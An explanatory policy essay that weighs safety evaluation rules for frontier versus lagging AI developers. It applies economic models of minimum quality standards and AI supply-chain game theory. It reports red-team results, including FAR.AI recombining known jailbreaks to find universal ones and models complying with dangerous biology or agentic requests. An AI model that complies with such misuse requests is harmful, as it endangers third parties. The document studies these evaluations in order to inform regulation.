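# Should AI safety evaluation rules target lagging developers or the frontier?

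## What evaluation regimes, minimum standards and lagging developers are

AI safety evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves when people use it or try to misuse it. Developers (the companies that build the models), government institutes and independent testing groups all run these tests. Poor results increasingly have consequences, such as a delayed release, limits on who gets access, or a requirement that the developer add protections before release. An evaluation regime is a set of binding or voluntary rules under which test results determine whether or how a developer may build or release a system.

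Many of these regimes are voluntary. AI companies began publishing their own testing protocols in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There are now also laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate biological risks, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains.

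A government could require every model on the market to pass a test of its safeguards, the technical protections that stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical attack. Or it could require tests before release, but only for the few most capable models in the world. An official could announce either rule in almost the same words, but they would affect different developers. The first would burden developers with poor safeguards, including some whose models are cheap and unremarkable. The second would exempt those developers and apply to a handful of rich companies, some of which have the best safeguards in the industry.

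### Floors, and what it means for a rule to bind

A minimum standard, or floor, is a rule for everyone. Nobody may sell or release a product whose quality or safety falls below it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes its draft minimum standard for AI in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The draft defines the attacks that a leading model should withstand, and it is based entirely on defences that competing developers already use in their products. Nobody has to comply with it, though FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition of public purchasing.

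A rule binds a developer if the developer must change what it does to comply, so a minimum standard that every product already meets binds nobody. A law requiring OpenAI to let outsiders test its flagship model for biological risk would change little today, because OpenAI already does this. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it had access to the model three weeks before its release in November. The law would bind if OpenAI wanted to stop, which is a real possibility because companies do retreat from voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger thresholds.

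Disclosure rules and licensing often appear alongside minimum standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses all three for the most capable models. Disclosure rules require developers to report or publish their test results but let them release the model whatever the results are. Licensing forbids release, and sometimes even training, until an authority gives permission.

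Even disclosure, the lightest of these, would require many developers to disclose more than they do now. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for 31. The companies may have run other tests privately.

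Unlike a disclosure rule, a minimum standard requires agreement on which test counts. The policy researchers Toner and Fist summarized a series of workshops held when the first proposals for regulating advanced AI were appearing. They thought reporting requirements were ready to implement but mandatory assessments were premature, because no agreed set of tests existed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.

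### Two kinds of test

A model passes a safeguard test by refusing, resisting misuse or behaving as intended. In the simplest version, the tester sends harmful requests and counts refusals. A model that refused everything would get top marks on this test, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that adds harmless requests on the same subjects. The index combines the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.

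Tougher evaluations also test how well a model holds up against an attacker. FAR.AI recombined known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, into several hundred thousand prompts to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. It scored each model by how much an attacker would spend to find one.

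Other testers watch what a model does as well as what it writes. The testing company Arena gave 15 models 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in an offline environment where the models could use software tools. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, models took a first step before refusing in 29.5% of cases.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, and a high score triggers further duties. Testers want to run it without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, therefore separates "safeguard evaluations" from "maximal capability evaluations", which testers run when a model is at its most powerful, typically before the developer has added safety guardrails.

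SecureBio tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. On a set of difficult virology questions, the model scored about 61% on those it answered, against 21.6% for human experts. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on tasks that involved evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders. SecureBio then measured how often the model refused these tasks. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, so the model's own training was the only protection, and it refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

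The same tasks can test either a model's safeguards or its dangerous capabilities, depending on which version of the model the tester has, and a regulator can attach consequences to either result. Evaluation-based regimes can therefore bind developers at opposite ends of the market. A minimum score on safeguard tests binds developers whose models score low, while a trigger on dangerous-capability tests binds those whose models score high.

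The remedies also differ. A developer that fails a safeguard test can often repair the model, as OpenAI did within about a week of hearing the preliminary findings. A developer whose model turns out to be dangerously capable will rarely want to make it less capable, so it adds protections or restricts access. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In such cases, the capability test determines which developers need strong safeguards, and a safeguard test can then establish whether they have them. A regime that uses the tests in this order sets a minimum standard only for the most capable models.

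How long a rule applies only to the leading developers depends on how it defines "frontier". Toner and Fist distinguish a frontier that moves with the field, so that a rule always applies to the current leaders, from a fixed threshold of risk. They prefer the moving definition, mainly because they want governments to see what is coming. Anderljung and colleagues define the frontier by risk, as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. With a fixed threshold, a rule written for today's leaders will eventually apply to models far behind the state of the art. This happens after the capability lag, the time between a frontier system reaching a level of capability and a cheaper or open-weight system reaching the same level. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer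 cannot withdraw it.

### Behind in capability, behind in safeguards

The term "laggard" in AI can refer to two kinds of developer. A capability laggard's best system is clearly less capable than frontier systems, and usually cheaper. A safeguard laggard has clearly weaker protections against harm than its peers, whatever its capability. Some developers are both, but many are only one or the other.

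| | Safeguards strong for its peer group | Safeguards clearly weaker than peers' |
|---|---|---|
| **At or near the capability frontier** | Anthropic, OpenAI | xAI (Grok 4.5) |
| **Behind the frontier, usually cheaper** | Thinking Machines (Inkling 2 Small, open-weight) | DeepSeek |

The top-left cell is the easiest to fill. In July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI led the capability ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, and the two companies had the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, though only a C+ and a C. xAI received an F. FAR.AI counted xAI's Grok 4.5 among four leading frontier models and broke its safeguards for an estimated $58, but found no universal jailbreak for the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested.

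DeepSeek also received an F, and it fits the description of a cheap follower. In a chart that the programmer Simon Willison discusses, its V4 Flash model does a task for about three cents, while the models that outscore it cost 40 cents to three dollars.

Inkling 2 Small is included because it complied with 3.6% of Arena's dangerous requests, the lowest share of the 15 models. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied with 44.2%. Arena tested only open-weight models, so the result doesn't show how Inkling compares with Claude or GPT. In an older comparison that includes closed models, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed scores on a Stanford safety benchmark of 0.79 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and 0.74 for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

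All of these placements can change, and some depend on the measure used. Google DeepMind came third in the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades a company's policies and governance as well as its models, yet FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a security vendor, put Grok 4.7, a later xAI model, in third place.

The distinction changes the answer because the two rules cover different developers. A minimum safeguard standard would bind those in the table's right-hand column, while a rule for the most capable models would apply to those in the top row. xAI comes under both, DeepSeek only under the minimum standard, Anthropic and OpenAI only under the frontier rule, and Thinking Machines under neither. A government that tried to regulate "laggards" but identified them by capability would burden Inkling 2 Small and miss Grok 4.5.

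The danger also depends on whether a developer lags in safeguards or in capability. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the models within reach that have the weakest safeguards. It limits this claim to frontier models, which makes sense because a refusal protects people only if the model could otherwise have given dangerous help. Taken strictly, the argument supports minimum standards for frontier developers now, and for developers behind the frontier once their models have caught up.

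Open-weight models complicate any minimum standard. OpenAI could protect GPT-6.2 Astra with both the model's own refusals and external classifiers, and the classifiers blocked all of SecureBio's screening-evasion requests even though the model itself refused almost none. Someone who downloads a model can leave such classifiers out. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without them and tests closed models through the developer's own service, because that is how a motivated attacker would encounter each. This seems the right way to measure risk, but it means that a developer who publishes its weights has to rely more on the model's own training to pass the same test.

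### Harm to buyers and harm to others

Economists have long studied what happens when a government forbids the sale of goods or services below a certain quality. They ask whether low-quality producers improve their products or withdraw them because complying costs more than staying in the market is worth. They also ask what happens to prices and to customers who could afford only the cheap version. These questions apply fairly directly to AI, since a developer with a weak, inexpensive model would face the same choice under a minimum standard for safeguards, and its users would face the same consequences.

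The main difference is who gets hurt. A patient who buys a bad drug or visits an incompetent clinic is the one harmed, and would usually choose a better one if they could recognize and afford it. Some AI harm also falls on the user. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and others over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. But much of the harm falls on people who never chose the model. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, and the weapons that concern FAR.AI and SecureBio would kill strangers.

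Buyers have less reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on strangers, and criminal buyers will prefer a model without it. Publishing test results helps patients avoid bad clinics, but it might also help attackers find poorly protected models. When a poor clinic closes, economists weigh the patients who lose access against those who escape bad treatment. When a poorly protected model leaves the market, its honest users lose a cheap and useful product, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the market. If the model is open-weight, even that benefit is uncertain because copies remain in circulation.

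Evidence on how producers and buyers respond to minimum standards comes from economic theory, models of competing AI developers, a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, and natural experiments and innovation studies in other markets. Test results, incident records, measurements of how far developers lag behind the frontier, and existing rules provide evidence on which AI developers such standards would constrain and which pose the danger.

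## What economic theory predicts when a minimum standard is imposed

Economists give two main reasons for banning low-quality goods. The first is that buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad ones, so bad sellers drive out good ones. The second is that even when buyers can judge quality, sellers may keep their products far apart in quality because this lets them charge more. A minimum standard can help with either problem, but one that is too strict can leave buyers worse off than no standard.

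### When buyers cannot see quality

*Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) builds on George Akerlof's suggestion that quality deteriorates in markets where sellers know more than buyers.

Suppose doctors range evenly in skill from 0 to 100, and another job would pay each doctor an income equal to their skill. Patients value a visit at one and a half times the doctor's skill, so everyone could gain if all the doctors practised. But patients cannot see skill, so every doctor charges the same fee. At a fee of 80, doctors with skill above 80 take other jobs. The rest have an average skill of 40, which makes a visit worth only 60 to patients. If the fee falls to 60, more doctors leave, the average drops to 30, and a visit is worth 45. The fee keeps falling until nobody practises.

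Suppose the government bans doctors with skill below 20. At a fee of 60, doctors with skill between 20 and 60 practise. Their average skill is 40, which makes a visit worth exactly 60, so patients will pay the fee and the ban makes a market possible. A floor of about 33 would attract even the best doctors, but a higher one would only exclude doctors patients would have been glad to see.

Leland found that minimum standards improve welfare in some such cases, though they are generally not the best possible remedy. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality generally causes this kind of decline, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Several of Leland's stronger conclusions fail if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs, unlike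 the doctors in the example above, where the better ones give up more by practising.

Certification is a gentler remedy than licensing because it tells buyers who is good but lets everyone practise. It would probably also work better, according to a summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist. Publishing AI test scores would be a kind of certification. The economist Berk is sceptical even of certification, and told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, while standards that force charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. The disagreement is partly about whether the gain from good sellers returning when bad ones leave is larger than the loss of competition.

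### A floor in a market with two sellers

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that when buyers can see quality perfectly, a minimum standard that binds only the worst seller leads the best seller to improve too. This result is the main theoretical case for regulating the worst seller.

*Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) uses a simple model of vertical differentiation, in which all buyers agree which product is better but differ in what they will pay for it. A high-quality firm (H) competes with a low-quality firm (L). Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer values a product of quality s at ts, so buying it at price p yields a benefit of ts − p. Each buyer buys at most one unit.

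Suppose a firm must spend s²/2 to reach quality s, however many units it sells. This cost is fixed, like spending on research, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The firms first choose their qualities, then observe each other's choices and set prices.

To solve the model, start with the prices. A buyer is indifferent between the two products when t equals (pH − pL)/(sH − sL), and everyone with a stronger taste for quality buys from H. A buyer is indifferent between L's product and nothing when t equals pL/sL. Buyers between these two points choose L, and the rest buy nothing. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, the results are:

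pH = 2sH(sH − sL) / (4sH − sL)

pL = sL(sH − sL) / (4sH − sL)

Both prices depend on the gap in quality, sH − sL. If the gap were zero, the firms would undercut each other until prices reached zero, and neither would recover what it had spent on quality. L could afford to make a better product, but it chooses a low quality because a better product would compete more directly with H's and bring down both prices.

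Suppose a government sets a floor slightly above L's quality and well below H's. L has to improve, which narrows the gap between them. Some of H's customers then find L's product an acceptable substitute, so H has to cut its price to keep them.

H can soften this by improving its own product. Its customers will pay more for a better product, and a wider quality gap reduces price competition. The narrower the gap, the more H gains from widening it. After L's forced improvement, extra quality therefore earns H more than it costs, so H improves until further improvement would earn no more than it costs. But because improvements get steadily more expensive, H restores only part of the gap. Buyers end up with two better products at lower prices relative to quality.

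### The worked example and the point of exit

Without a floor, solving for the qualities as well gives sH ≈ 0.253 and sL ≈ 0.048. At that point, a small increase in H's quality adds revenue and cost at the same rate, 0.2533 per unit of quality. If a floor raises L's quality to 0.06 while H's stays the same, H's revenue from further improvement rises to 0.2553 per unit, while the cost is still 0.2533. H therefore raises its quality to about 0.255.

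The table shows what happens as the minimum standard gets stricter. Profits are net of the cost of quality, and "buyers served" is the share of potential buyers who buy from either firm.

| Floor | Top quality | Top price | Low quality | Low price | Buyers served | H's profit | L's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 79% | 0.0244 | 0.0015 |
| 0.06 | 0.255 | 0.104 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0014 |
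| 0.08 | 0.260 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 81% | 0.0190 | 0.0009 |
| 0.096, just before exit | 0.264 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.017 | 83% | 0.0159 | 0 |
| Just above, after exit | 0.250 | 0.125 | – | – | 50% | 0.0313 | – |

Until L exits, the minimum standard makes all buyers better off, including those who would have bought the better product anyway, and more people buy, as Ronnen predicts. A result from the randomised trial of minimum standards in Kenyan clinics matches this prediction.

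However, doubling L's quality from 0.048 to 0.096 raises H's by only about 4%, while H's price falls by 14%. H's customers therefore gain more from the lower price than from the better product. Much of their gain comes out of H's profit, which falls by about a third.

L can gain from a mild floor. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) explains that the floor commits L to a higher quality than it would have chosen alone, and that buyers pay for that quality. In this example the gain is negligible, and it disappears once the floor passes about 0.0485.

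L just breaks even at a floor of about 0.096 and leaves the market if the floor is any higher. With no rival to differentiate itself from, H then offers a quality of 0.25 and charges 0.125. Top quality falls by about 5%, the price rises by 35%, and only half of potential buyers are served. Everyone who bought something before is worse off than they would have been with no floor.

The best floor in this example is just below the level at which L exits. Buyers' gains and firms' profits total 0.069 without a floor, rise to 0.074 just before L exits, and then fall to 0.063. A regulator who aims for the best floor but slightly overestimates what L can afford will therefore leave the total lower than it would be with no floor. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, thinks regulators are unlikely to know firms' costs well enough to find the best level, and expects them to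 choose one in response to public concern.

The safe range also depends on the cost of entering the market. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, model an established firm with quality fixed at 1 and a newcomer that must pay an entry cost. If that cost is 0.01, the newcomer can still break even with a quality floor of 0.89. If it is 0.02, the highest workable floor is 0.67, and above about 0.021 the newcomer stays out even without a floor. They therefore recommend limiting how much the established firm may sell, which gives the newcomer a protected share of the market and a reason to invest in quality. They admit that few real markets work this way.

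### More firms, and other ways of competing

Ronnen's result depends on the market having only two firms. In 1998 Carlo Scarpa added a third and found that a minimum standard led the best firm to lower its quality.

Pezzino explains why. When the minimum standard raises the quality of the worst product, the middle firm faces a closer competitor. Improving its own product would restore that distance, but it would cost money and bring the firm closer to the best one. In Scarpa's model, the middle firm improves anyway. The best firm then has a closer rival, which gives it a reason to improve, but more intense price competition throughout the market makes the highest quality less profitable. The second effect is stronger, so the best firm lowers its quality. Consumers as a group still gain, but average quality falls, and the firms lose more than consumers gain.

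How firms compete also matters. In Ronnen's model, they set prices and serve everyone who wants to buy. In the main alternative, Cournot competition, firms choose how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take that amount. This may describe AI developers better when they are short of computing power, since they must then decide in advance how much service to supply. Such competition is usually gentler. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that even a mild floor then reduces total welfare. According to Pezzino, average quality still rises and consumers still gain, but both firms lose profits, and their combined losses exceed the consumers' gains.

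Pezzino combines the two changes in a model of three firms that compete in quantities. The best firm again raises its quality, while the middle one lowers its own. Raising the floor by 0.01 raises top quality by only about 0.0001. In Ronnen's two-firm model, the same change starting from no floor would raise it by about 0.0014. Total welfare falls if all three firms are domestic.

Brand loyalty can reverse the leader's response to a minimum standard even with two firms. In Garella's model, buyers care about quality but also prefer one brand or the other, and everyone buys something. A firm earns more from improving its product when it has more customers. When a standard improves the follower's product, the leader loses customers, so it earns less from quality and lowers its own. If brand preference has a strength of 1 and the follower's cost of quality is twice the leader's, then without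 a standard the leader's quality is 0.356 and the follower's is 0.156. A minimum of 0.25 lowers the leader's quality to 0.344. Average quality can go up or down, and the leader's customers are worse off. People who have become used to one chatbot may resemble Garella's buyers more than Ronnen's.

Ronnen's result holds up better when the assumption about costs changes. In his model, quality is a one-off expense. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) instead lets the cost of making each unit depend on its quality. As Garella reports, it still finds that a mild floor raises both firms' quality and total welfare but lowers the leader's profit. This matters for AI because safeguards involve both kinds of cost. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is mostly a one-off expense, while a classifier that screens every request adds to the cost of each use.

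### Innovation

These models compare one stable situation with another, but regulators also care whether products keep improving. According to Boccard and Wauthy's summary, John Maxwell found in 1998 that minimum standards reduce welfare in the long run because they weaken incentives to innovate.

Garella (2004), in *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?*, shows that a minimum standard can reduce the leader's research even if every firm already meets the standard when it is introduced. In his model, only the leader can invest in research that makes quality cheaper. Without a standard, this research lets the leader offer a better product, and the follower responds by lowering its own quality, which wins the leader still more customers. A standard set at the follower's current quality prevents that response, so the leader expects to gain less from research and does less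 of it.

Garella calls this a counter-example and does not claim such standards are bad policy, since he does not work out how much research would be best for society. McCannon (2018), in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, reaches a similar result when innovation is uncertain. The standard raises the expected quality of the worse product, but under reasonable conditions it lowers the expected quality of the better one.

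These results weaken the argument that governments can leave the leaders alone because a minimum standard for the laggards will push the leaders to improve too. The leaders' AI safety research also benefits other developers, who can adopt the safeguards it produces. A minimum standard that discouraged this research could eventually make the laggards less safe as well.

### Floors as a weapon against rivals

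In the worked example, H's profit falls steadily as the floor rises, then almost doubles when L exits. A leading firm therefore has reason to oppose a moderately strict standard but to welcome one strict enough to remove its competitors, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule benefits anyone else.

*Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) shows that a leader may also be able to use a moderate minimum standard to drive out a rival that would otherwise have survived.

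The worked example shows one way this might happen. With a floor of 0.09, both firms survive if they choose their qualities at the same time, and H offers about 0.262. If H can commit first, it could instead choose 0.21, which is so close to the floor that price competition would leave L with a small loss, so L stays out. H's profit is then 0.030 instead of 0.017, and buyers get a worse product at a higher price. Without a floor this would not work, because L could choose a cheaper, lower quality further from H's.

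A floor can even drive out a firm whose product easily meets it. Lutz considers a foreign firm that sells the better product although its cost of quality is 50% higher than its domestic rival's. If the domestic firm's costs are as in the worked example, the foreign firm offers a quality of about 0.171 and the domestic firm 0.043. A floor of about 0.086 is only half the foreign firm's quality, but the domestic firm can no longer profit from selling the cheaper product, so it raises its quality to 0.25. The foreign firm cannot make money against that and leaves. If the foreign firm has the lower costs, the same floor drives out the domestic firm.

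In *Minimum Quality Standards and Equilibrium Selection with Asymmetric Firms*, Bonroy and Constantatos (2005) also find that a high minimum standard can favour a domestic firm over a more efficient foreign rival, and warn that such protectionism is hard to detect. So a rule that binds only some firms can still change what the others do and whether they survive.

Leaders can also influence the standard. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) starts from the usual two-firm result, in which a minimum standard raises both firms' quality and total welfare but reduces the industry's profits. It then considers what happens when the leader can commit to a quality before the government writes its rule. Because the rule can no longer change the leader's quality, the government chooses a weaker standard, and welfare falls.

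The published version, *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (2000), concludes that voluntary leadership, though often publicly praised, may be less good for society than it looks. It also concludes that long delays between passing a law and putting its rules into effect are dangerous, because they give leaders time to commit.

AI developers have had several years to choose their safeguards, and those choices can determine how demanding a standard is. FAR.AI's draft, for example, requires only defences that some developers already use. The model gives regulators a reason to consider what level of protection the risks call for, as well as what the best companies currently do, though it does not prove that companies adopted safeguards to get weaker rules.

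### When buyers do not pay for safety

The biggest difference between these models and AI safety is that buyers in the models pay for the quality that the government regulates. The leading firm in Ronnen's model improves its product because a better product earns more money, whereas AI users have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers.

If buyers place no value on safeguards of this kind, extra safety earns a developer nothing, and a developer that cares only about profit will do the minimum. A minimum standard raises everyone below it to the required level, but nobody goes further. The leader has no reason to restore its advantage in safety, because that advantage never allowed it to charge more.

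If Ronnen's mechanism worked for AI safety, a government could regulate the developers with the weakest safeguards and expect the best ones to improve by themselves. If buyers don't pay for safety, the government has to set requirements for the leading developers directly, at the level it wants them to reach.

Some buyers do pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build products on someone else's language model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. These businesses bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so they will pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. But the paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and it finds that even for everyday errors the developer may invest too little in safety, because it does not receive the full benefit of that investment.

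Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger safeguards than several competitors, so something other than the law must be motivating them. It may be business customers, reputation, their employees' convictions or the prospect of regulation. Whether they would do more if the laggards caught up depends on which of these matters most. A company that wants to be visibly safer than its rivals might do more, as Ronnen predicts, while one worried about a scandal has no particular reason to.

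Some safeguards also make a product less useful. A model that refuses dangerous questions about chemistry may refuse some innocent ones too. *Minimum quality standards in a horizontally differentiated market* (Maxwell, 2000) studies environmental improvements that make a product worse in other ways, and finds that labelling may fail to produce the hoped-for competition over quality. A properly designed minimum standard could still benefit all consumers. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) finds that the low-quality firm can dominate a market if buyers care much more about a product's basic benefit than about its quality. If the basic benefit of an AI model is its capability and the regulated quality is its safeguards, a model with weak safeguards could become the most popular.

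Ronnen's models also have only one kind of quality, whereas AI developers differ in both capability and safeguards. Most buyers probably pay for capability, and a safety floor might do little to narrow the capability gap between developers. If so, it would not start the price competition that benefits buyers in Ronnen's models.

The prediction that strict floors cause exit holds up better, and exit could happen sooner if buyers do not reward safety. In the worked example, L can spend about 0.0046 on quality before it leaves, because a better product brings in more revenue. If compliance brought in no extra revenue, any added cost above 0.0015, L's whole profit without a floor, would drive it out. The same cost would take about 6% of H's profit. A requirement that a frontier developer would hardly notice could therefore drive out a lagging developer that earns little from its cheap model,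 even if that model is too weak to do much harm.

A minimum standard can also increase total harm by lowering prices. Garella describes a model by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero in which an emission standard makes each product cleaner but also intensifies price competition, so people buy more and total pollution can rise. Similarly, a safeguard standard might make each use of an AI model safer but still increase total harm if it led to much more use.

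Still, harm to others strengthens the general case for a minimum standard. Ronnen notes that his results favour minimum standards more strongly when high-quality products also benefit people who did not buy them, and he gives safety products as an example. Harm to others also changes how to judge a product's exit from the market. In the worked example, L's exit is a pure loss because its product harmed nobody. The exit of a poorly protected AI model could be a net gain, but only if the model was capable enough to do serious harm.

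## Game-theoretic models of safety rules for AI developers

Economists designed most models of minimum standards for ordinary goods. Since 2024, several researchers have modelled AI developers and the businesses that build on their AI systems. None of the papers discussed here tests its main prediction against what developers did after a real rule took effect. Only two use measured data, one to check an assumption and the other to choose realistic numbers for its model.

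### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms in a supply chain. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue.

The regulator first announces two minimum safety levels, one for the generalist's model and one for the specialist's finished product. Either minimum can be zero. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist brings its model to a safety level g, and the specialist raises this to s. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

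In the simplest version, revenue equals the finished product's safety level, s. The generalist contributes g of that safety at a cost of g², and the specialist adds the rest at a cost of (s − g)². If the firms split revenue evenly and there are no floors, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.50.

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than it already reaches, and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist then knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever model it receives. If the generalist does no safety work, the product ends up only 0.01 less safe, and the generalist loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does all the safety work and makes almost no profit, but this is still better for it than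 walking away.

Without the floor, the generalist could not rely on the specialist to make up for a cut in safety. The specialist would add only its usual 0.25, so any cut by the generalist would make the finished product less safe by the same amount.

The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, keeping the split even.

| Floor | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
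|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor on the specialist below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor just above 0.375 lowers final safety the most, by about a quarter. A floor at or above 0.50, the level the firms would have chosen anyway, cannot lower safety, but one above 2 would make both firms abandon the product.

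The effect is smaller in the paper's own worked example, where the firms choose the split that maximizes their joint profit after they learn the rule. With a floor of 0.49, the generalist takes 88% of the revenue and lowers its own level only from 0.25 to 0.245. Final safety still falls to 0.49, and the specialist earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both firms something, some floor on the specialist alone backfires. The range of such floors widens as the generalist's share grows.

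Placing the floor on the generalist avoids the problem. In the table, a floor of 0.35 on the generalist produces a final safety level of 0.60, the same as a floor of 0.60 on the specialist. In each case the unregulated firm gains at the regulated firm's expense.

Floors on both firms can do better still. With floors of 0.50 and 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm benefits when the other does more safety work, but neither can trust the other's promise to do it unless the law enforces it. For any split that gives both firms a share, raising the generalist's level slightly and the final level by twice as much leaves both better off.

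Simulations in which the firms also invest in performance gave similar results. In one example with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist prevented this.

### What carries over to leaders and laggards

The model's generalist and specialist are business partners, whereas a leading AI developer and a lagging one are usually rivals. Anthropic gets no share of DeepSeek's revenue, and safety work at DeepSeek does not make Claude safer. A safety floor that bound only DeepSeek would therefore not let Anthropic offload its own safety work, so the model is not evidence that regulating laggards makes leaders careless.

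It applies more directly when one company builds on another's model. If a government tested only finished applications, the original developer might leave more of the safety work to its customers. The same could happen when a company adapts an open-weight model, but a developer that gives its model away and takes no share of the revenue may have had little reason to invest in safety anyway.

The model's result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they pay nothing for it, the generalist does no safety work even without a rule, so a weak floor can't reduce that work. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for rules on everyday errors, which customers are more likely to pay to avoid, than for rules on help with weapons.

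The warning about floors set just below current practice also applies to rivals, but for a different reason. Garella found that such a floor can reduce the leader's research.

### When profit alone pays for safety

Safety rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model, in which several competing businesses build on one provider's language model. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

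Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares before the generalist starts work, so the generalist keeps its share even if it leaves everything to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates afterwards, so if it has skimped on safety, its customers face a larger bill for meeting the standard and will pay less for the AI model. Tsoy's timing is probably closer to how businesses buy access to AI models today, since they can usually try a model before committing to it.

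In the main version of the model, the provider is not liable for accidents and invests in safety only to earn higher fees. If businesses pay a flat subscription, it invests beyond its starting level when

m × φ × ρ × min(v, λ) > c

Here m is the number of businesses, φ is the share of each business's gain that the provider captures (its bargaining power), and ρ measures how well the provider's general safety data transfers to the businesses' tasks. The first unit of relevant safety data is worth v to a business, which could produce it itself at a cost of λ. The provider's cost per unit is c.

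With ten customers and φ and ρ both equal to 0.5, the provider invests if a unit costs less than 2.5 times the smaller of v and λ. It can spend more than a single customer would because the same training benefits all ten.

The provider may still invest less than would be best for the whole industry. If everyone coordinated to maximize their joint profit, φ would drop out of the condition. In the same example, the provider would then do about four times as much safety training, as long as the businesses still did some of their own. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for the extra training, but each negotiates separately.

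The finished products need not be less safe as a result, because the businesses can make up the difference, though they duplicate one another's work. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because part of each business's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

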